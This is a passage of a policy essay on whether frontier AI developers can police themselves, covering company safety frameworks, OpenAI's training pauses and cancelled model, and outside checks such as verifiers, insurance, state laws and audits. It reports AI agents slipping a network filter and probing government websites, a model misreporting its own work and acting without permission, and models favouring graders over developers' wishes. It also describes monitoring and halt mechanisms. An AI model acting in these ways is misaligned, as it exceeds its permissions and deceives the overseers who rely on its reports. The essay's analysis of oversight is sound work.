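The stakes are high. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which draws on a securities filing. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

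Anthropic could still sell its existing models while it held back a new one, so it would lose less than $1.3 billion for each week of delay. A better estimate uses its growth. Revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, and the same rise again would bring it to $25 billion in the fourth. If holding back a model for four weeks set this growth back by four weeks, fourth-quarter revenue would be about 11%, or $2.8 billion, lower. A two-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion.

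These estimates are probably high, since customers also keep finding uses for models already on sale. But a delay could cost more if it let a rival win large customers permanently. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so either sum would certainly matter to it.

The company also has more to lose from a scandal than it did when it was small. It listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost its owners $13 billion. If cutting corners saved $2.8 billion but had a one-in-four chance of causing such a fall, the expected loss would be $3.25 billion, and waiting would be the better choice. Growth has therefore raised both sides of the inequality, the gain from cutting corners and the potential loss from a scandal. The larger potential loss gives a developer little reason to wait if it thinks nobody will find out, or if investors would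 punish the delay more than the violation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, takes careless competitors into account. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if a model reaches Critical.

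But if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and provide evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's. An internal group advises on safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and doesn't need the agreement of anyone outside the company.

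Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer, made a firmer promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Stelling and colleagues regard this kind of commitment as part of good risk management. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, in a policy update that Williams and Freund call the most significant yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

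Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish regular risk reports, whatever its rivals do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that developers of the most capable models should make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful governments couldn't use those models to cause a catastrophe.

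An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

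Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where some competitor is careless, or too secretive for anyone to tell. This is roughly its current situation, since several developers are close together and can't see much of one another's safety work. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Outsiders can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise, because Anthropic wouldn't be breaking any commitment if it chose not to pause.

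Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others moved ahead, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

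Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. One earlier change shows how hard such complaints are to judge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The company reported the lapse itself, and its explanation that the old schedule had encouraged rushed testing is plausible, but it still relaxed the rule it had broken.

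Some developers have made their safety promises depend on what competitors do. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, treated a risk as critical only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An equally dangerous model from a competitor could therefore lower the risk rating of Meta's own model.

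### A conditional strategy or no rule?

A developer can sensibly adopt a rule that it will drop if a rival breaks it. In a repeated game, players who always cooperate never punish cheating. A developer has less to gain from being careless if it expects its rivals to respond by being careless too.

When players stop cooperating with a cheat, the cheat suffers. But if OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival, the rival loses some of its advantage and the public has to live with a second poorly guarded model. OpenAI's clause also sets no date or condition for restoring the safeguards once the rival improves, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model return to their agreement after a fixed period.

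A developer that loosens its rules to match a rival's may add little risk if its model only gives terrorists help that another model already offers. But each careless developer adds its own chance of a disastrous accident, because one developer's model escaping from a test doesn't make another's any safer.

Anthropic's argument has a different weakness, which is that any company can consider itself the careful developer. If all of them do, each will keep developing AI because of the others. Still, a careful developer that fell far behind might lose its influence over the industry.

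The two companies also treat doubt differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it can relax its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't tell. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information. OpenAI's clause is closer to the tennis rule that gives doubtful balls to the opponent. It is a real conditional rule, although OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. Anthropic no longer has a rule about pausing in a close race against careless or secretive rivals, and relies on its own judgement instead.

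### OpenAI's two pauses

Less than six months after Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI stopped some of its work while others carried on. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

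OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm must immediately pause the training run or test.

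OpenAI seems to have kept a burdensome rule here. Its framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI tightened its controls when it knew only that Astra might be one. But it began that work after a break-in had already embarrassed it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

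OpenAI made the decision to pause for two weeks itself, and the public heard about the pause only after it was over. Hugging Face could confirm the breach, but not that OpenAI had stopped any training.

The next pause came after an agent that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filter on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed this couldn't happen when it made its safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to proceed. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

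*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Outsiders could check some of those incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that the agents had not reached any nonpublic information. The evaluator Transluce reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

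OpenAI promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had more safeguards, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what had changed by November. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could test these measures, but the public had to take OpenAI's word that it had stopped and that the repairs were good enough for it to start again.

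The pauses are also evidence about Anthropic's argument. Anthropic did not join the August pause, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI paused alone twice, and in December it still had one of the strongest models on the market. So a developer can apparently pause alone for a couple of weeks and stay competitive, though nobody has tried it for six months.

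*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post of 30 November in which the company said that pausing alone put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed that all developers accept common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before going beyond each one. It didn't specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

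### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was due to reach customers in October, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's researchers found that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without the user's permission.

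Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Researchers' concerns stopped a release this time, which matters because OpenAI's executives had put a release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings earlier in the year.

Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't go on sale, but it was much harder to check why. OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard, and outsiders couldn't try the model. The company also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since a model that misreports its work is a worse product. The announcement came the evening before the meeting at the White House, when restraint would have looked especially good. This doesn't mean the safety concerns were a pretext, since a company can have several reasons for one decision. OpenAI presumably gave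 up some sales, though the loss was limited because it introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation but warned that without mandatory standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing." He was still waiting for OpenAI to answer his questions about GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released.

### A discovery that two rivals kept back

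On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and said the companies were withholding their methods. They told the US government before the public, so officials may have influenced the decision to withhold the methods.

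Outsiders could confirm more in this case than in the others. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The confirmation supports the companies' account of what they found, but it doesn't show how well they are guarding the methods or which of their employees and models can use them.

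Keeping the methods secret probably hurt the companies less than a pause would have. They gave up some scientific credit but still got the publicity, and both rely on cryptography to protect their own systems. The decision is still useful evidence of cooperation, because either company could have published alone and taken the credit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had a custom to follow in handling such a discovery. Security researchers have long warned the people who can repair a flaw before describing it in public. AI developers have no equally settled custom for deciding when to stop training a model.

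### How much culture do the developers share?

The developers do share a vocabulary. Anthropic and OpenAI both write about capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and both want developers to use evidence to argue that it is safe to continue. Some of this spread by imitation, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

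Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "north star" for rules they aren't ready to be bound by. Anthropic calls its recommendations for the industry the "north star" for its planning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning.

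Like Altman and Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". By August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter that used it. Axios calls the term "more anodyne" and points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Companies can sign a letter about pacing without agreeing on how fast is too fast.

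Developers agree less on that question. Zuckerberg and Huang are less worried than the others, and even OpenAI and Anthropic disagree in public. Altman has criticised people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a veiled reference to Amodei. Rivals can dislike each other and still play fairly, as ultimate teams often do. The bigger problem is that in August OpenAI thought it had to pause and Anthropic thought it didn't. Both may have been right, since their safeguards differed, but they had no agreed standard for judging each other's decisions.

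Ultimate players learn such a standard almost as soon as they learn to throw, from experienced players who explain the rules during games that hardly matter. By the time a player competes for a title, she has called and contested dozens of fouls and seen how others react. She may still be biased in a close final, but she and everyone else on the field know that fouling on purpose is cheating.

A new AI developer has no such apprenticeship. It may have raised a billion dollars before it has a product, and its first hard decision about safety could be whether to delay the model its investors are waiting for. Until companies have faced more of these decisions, newcomers will have few precedents to learn from.

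Individual researchers may share more of a culture than their employers do. They move between companies, and at OpenAI they raised the objections that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but they needed executives to act on those objections.

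## What kind of outside check makes self-policing believable?

Several older industries have promised to police themselves, and researchers have had time to measure what they did. According to Nash's survey of American trade associations' environmental codes, such codes appear in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators both fit that description by the 1980s, but the nuclear operators' promise seems to have worked much better.

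### The chemical companies' promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

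The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had not expelled any.

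King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme made its members cleaner, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must send to the government. The data covered 3,606 sites belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The paper gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each site's emissions with those expected from a site of its size in the same line of business, so that a factory would not look dirty just because it was large.

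Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, and cautious about claiming that it slowed it.

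The whole industry cut its emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half over those years, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that its membership had not caused.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have prevented accidents or injuries to workers, which emissions data don't show. But the findings fit Cunningham's earlier argument, in *Policing Pollution* (1994), about the difficulty of getting chemical companies to act together.

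Dirty companies had a good reason to join, because after an accident a member could point out that it had followed the industry's accepted code. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two problems this protection creates. Companies with the most to hide are keen to join (adverse selection), and once they have joined they can make less effort (moral hazard). The White House accord could offer the same protection, since careless and careful signatories can both say they signed it.

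King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because the law required every large chemical site to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable record, so if the accord failed in the same way, researchers might not be able to show it.

### What the nuclear operators had

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The institute inspects each member's plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants, and it tells the operators' chief executives how their plants compare. Inspectors who run similar reactors can recognize a badly kept control room, and a chief executive with a poor rating has to face the other chief executives, whose opinions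 matter most to him.

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why the institute did better than Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition among them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

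The book's title refers to the operators' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. A power company also gained little from a distant operator's troubles, because it couldn't easily take over that operator's customers. AI developers share some of this risk, since a disaster caused by one model could bring strict laws for all of them. But a developer may also profit from a rival's accident, because a customer who loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day.

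It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety the institute caused, because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The nuclear and chemical industries also differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examines the role of the law in a larger sample of American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through.

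This suggests that a voluntary promise can be worth having, but works best where an inspector already visits. It also suggests that self-policing is least useful for the companies that most need to improve. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's similar view that effective programmes rely on outside pressure to discipline members, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care later moved towards outside verification.

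### The authority that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to copy a self-regulator from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms, whose fees fund it. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business.

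Google proposed something similar for AI in June 2026. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) described an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further and called for a body that would test the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would at first give the body access voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive.

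Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight.

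The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The reports did not explain what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

Not every developer wants a joint standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The accord Zuckerberg reportedly drafted later that month does not create one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI,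 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

Gomez has a commercial interest in this, but he has a point. A $20 million test is a nuisance to Google but a serious obstacle to a small company. A body run by the market leaders could choose such a test only because it is thorough and still keep out competitors.

The lack of government backing is also a problem because a developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage that defies FINRA can lose the right to operate. Meta might never join. The nearest equivalent in sport is sailing's protest committee, but a crew that loses a protest can't withdraw from the committee's authority and keep its place in the results. The chemical association's record also suggests that members may hesitate to expel one another even when their rules allow it.

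A government tester wouldn't automatically solve this. Tech Policy Press points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the federal government, works through voluntary agreements with developers, so it has to wait for an invitation, as the observer in Toronto did in 1991.

### Private verifiers with a licence

Another proposal gives the government a larger role. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea, which she calls "regulatory markets", partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version called "private governance" and compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

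Several legislatures have considered using outside verifiers to check AI developers, as AI Frontiers describes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how each company manages risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers for a multiyear trial. Their certificate would give a developer some help defending itself in court. A California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers much stronger protection from lawsuits, but it failed.

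The developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as if a golfer could hire her own marker and replace him if he counted more strokes than she liked.

Suppose a developer pays a verifier $5 million a year, and a critical report would make the developer 40 percentage points more likely to switch to another verifier. Honesty then costs the verifier an expected $2 million in next year's fees. Leniency costs it money only if officials find out and revoke its licence. If the licence is worth $30 million and officials catch one lenient report in twenty, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the verifier is better off being lenient. If they catch one in ten, the expected loss rises to $3 million, which is enough to make honesty the better choice.

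The numbers are invented, but the example suggests two fixes. Officials can check the verifiers' work more often, although they would then need some of the expertise the scheme was meant to spare them. Or a public body can assign verifiers to developers, so that a verifier who writes a critical report no longer risks losing a client. A legal shield makes the problem worse because it makes a lenient certificate more valuable to the company buying it.

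### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

The preferred check in the AI Frontiers essay is compulsory liability insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at risk. An insurer could inspect a company before offering cover, charge more for weak safeguards, or refuse cover. If the law required cover, a developer that every insurer refused would have to stop.

College tennis dealt with false claims about serves touching the net by adopting a rule that left players nothing to gain by making them. Insurance similarly changes what a developer gains by being careless, but it requires more judgement than the tennis rule because somebody has to estimate how dangerous each developer is.

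That estimate is easier for car insurers, who see thousands of crashes a year, than for anyone insuring against a disaster that has never happened. Policies also cap payouts. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer's policy pays up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $10 million, so a premium based on that payout would reflect 1% of the expected damage.

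Insurance should therefore work better for moderate, fairly frequent harm, such as a model breaking into a company's computers, than for the worst cases. Insurers may also not want to cover AI risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies.

### What state laws already require

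Three states have put legal duties on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

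These laws mostly improve self-reporting. Like a golfer signing her scorecard, the developer makes a statement that can get it into trouble if false. A deadline in hours also leaves less room for argument than a promise to report "promptly". But somebody in the company still has to notice the incident and decide it counts. The 72-hour rule would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's filter any sooner, because the company hadn't noticed it.

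An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Its revenue threshold is the same as New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. However, the developer still hires the auditor, and a vague framework would make the audit easy to pass.

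State reports could eventually give researchers something like the emissions data that King and Lenox used, if officials publish enough of them. But the state laws may not survive. Koonin (2026) notes that a December 2025 executive order sought to override state regulation of AI, and that the administration has since asked Congress for national legislation.

### How closely should an auditor look?

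An audit can mean reading a company's published documents or spending months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company with good results from an audit at a low level may still be less safe than one with mixed results at a high level.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust, and examines the company as a whole, including its security and decision-making. The paper recommends level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

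Levels 3 and 4 require the auditor to take even less for granted. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any company deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusions. Nobody can do this yet, partly because the technical tools don't exist, so even a good audit still depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

METR's work inside Anthropic had some features of level 2, but it didn't cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine all of a company because danger can arise in any part of it. For example, a model that passes every test can still do great harm if the company lets somebody steal it.

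They also want audit findings to expire when circumstances change. A report on a company's safeguards may be out of date within weeks if the company changes the model. Ultimate has a simpler version of this problem, since a team's excellent spirit score from last year doesn't show whether a player just touched the disc.

A company's control over an audit's scope can matter as much as its control over what the auditor publishes. The researchers Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, and worked through about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI wrote in its own report that its training had reinforced some cheating, so the agreement excluded one of the most important causes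 from independent review.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks outsiders should examine training itself. It proposes giving them access to unfinished versions of a model, the data and rewards that shaped it, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a model might behave deceptively partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final tests.

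Apollo's own research gives some reason to worry. In one scenario, an early version of an OpenAI research model chose pleasing the grader over respecting its developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. OpenAI had given this model no safety training, so a commercial model might not change as much. Apollo also hopes to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit if developers accepted the proposal. But developers would benefit too, because assessors could work during training and wouldn't have to delay a release.

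### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Developers often say that they can't let auditors see more without giving away valuable secrets. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions in a safety test, it can train its next model to answer them, and the score is no longer a reliable measure of safety. Until recently, one side usually had to risk exposing its secrets, because either the auditor sent its questions to the company's servers or the company handed over its model.

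In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tried to get around this with a "double-blind" test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using unpublished questions from the nonprofit MLCommons. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

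The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. It worked roughly like this:

1. Google and AVERI each submitted the code they wanted to run, and both had to approve the plan before anything started.
2. The hardware produced a signed record of the code that the enclave was running, so neither side could secretly substitute another program.
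3. Google sent its model and AVERI sent its questions, both encrypted.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Google's program for running the model also contained trade secrets, but AVERI needed to know that the program wouldn't copy AVERI's questions and send them out. Google was therefore allowed to hide parts of the code, but the hidden parts could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated these steps. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, had used only a public model and public data.

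The 2026 test fell short of its design. Adapting all of Google's code to the approved list would have taken too much work, so some of it was not inspected, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's own services also signed and checked the record of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. MINT Research reports that the protection added less than 5% to the computing cost. The legal agreements and code reviews took far more effort.

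Google chose an easy case. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, had been generally available for about a year, and fit on a single chip. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how the model performed.

The method removes one of the better excuses for refusing an outside test. It is like a rule of play that doesn't require anyone to judge whether a player is honest. But it only protects a test of a finished model, so an auditor would still need interviews and internal records to judge the company's conduct.

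AVERI took no payment for this test. It refuses money from frontier developers and their executives, although it accepts free use of several companies' models. Refusing this money may be hard to sustain if every large developer needs an audit each year. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select".

### How the checks compare

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What it can see | What it can impose | Nearest device in sport |
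|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The developers that set it up | Probably its members | Whatever members agree to show it | Undecided | A protest committee that a crew can leave |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | How the company manages risk | A bad report to federal overseers | A scorecard whose marker the player hires |
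| Compulsory insurance | The developer, among willing insurers | The developer, and the insurer after an accident | What the insurer demands before offering cover | A higher price, or no cover | A rule that removes the gain from a false claim |
| California and New York laws | State officials enforce them | Taxpayers; developers pay to comply | Published frameworks and incident reports | Fines | A signed scorecard |
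| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | What the auditor needs to judge compliance | A published summary that may be critical | A scorecard with a marker |
| Double-blind test | The developer and the tester, by agreement | AVERI took no fee in the 2026 trial | A model's answers to secret questions | Nothing | A rule that needs no judgement of honesty |

None of these is quite like an observer in ultimate, who is there during play and has the power to act. The FRONTIER Act might come closest if federal overseers acted on the verifiers' reports. The nuclear operators had a similar arrangement, in which industry experts found the problem and the government could shut the plant.

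Several of these checks would also work better together. For example, an insurer could charge less to a company with a level 2 audit, and a state could require the double-blind method when a developer objects that an auditor would learn its secrets. To check the auditors themselves, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation, with standards that need the government's final approval. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

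### Should private bodies do the job?

Supporters of private oversight mainly argue that governments are too slow and know too little. Hadfield and Ball both think organisations close to the technology could write better rules and keep them current. City Journal makes a broader case for self-regulation, drawing on a paper by the law professor Aram Gavoor. Legislation moves slowly, and a law's technical definitions can be out of date soon after it passes, which is a real danger in an industry whose leading models change every few months.

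City Journal's essay also recommends self-regulation to the industry as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", which is what critics suspect it is. Gavoor argues that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government away. If so, they have less reason to continue once the threat of regulation has passed, and a successful campaign for self-regulation could remove the pressure that made self-regulation work.

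Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is the most direct critic. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on making developers' decisions serve the public interest. In an earlier piece on the Trump administration's AI policy, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself." He thinks democratic institutions should write the rules because they answer to everyone the technology affects. Most Americans seem to agree. According to Lawfare, 80% of adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

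The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since almost nobody in this debate thinks that officials should do all the testing or that companies should answer only to one another. City Journal's most ambitious example is a body that the industry designs and Congress then gives oversight and enforcement powers like FINRA's. A Brookings article calls Hassabis's proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving" but accepts that such standards could serve the public if governments and companies implemented them properly. Ball and Hadfield want the state to license private verifiers, and the AI Frontiers essay relies on private insurers.

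The three developers' plan has moved away from this common ground. They originally asked for federal oversight, which would have given their authority some power over companies that refused to cooperate. Without it, the authority could still agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, train auditors, who are in short supply, and give a future Congress something to build on. But its rulings would bind only the developers that chose to accept them, and a company planning to release a model it hadn't tested properly would be the least likely to accept them.
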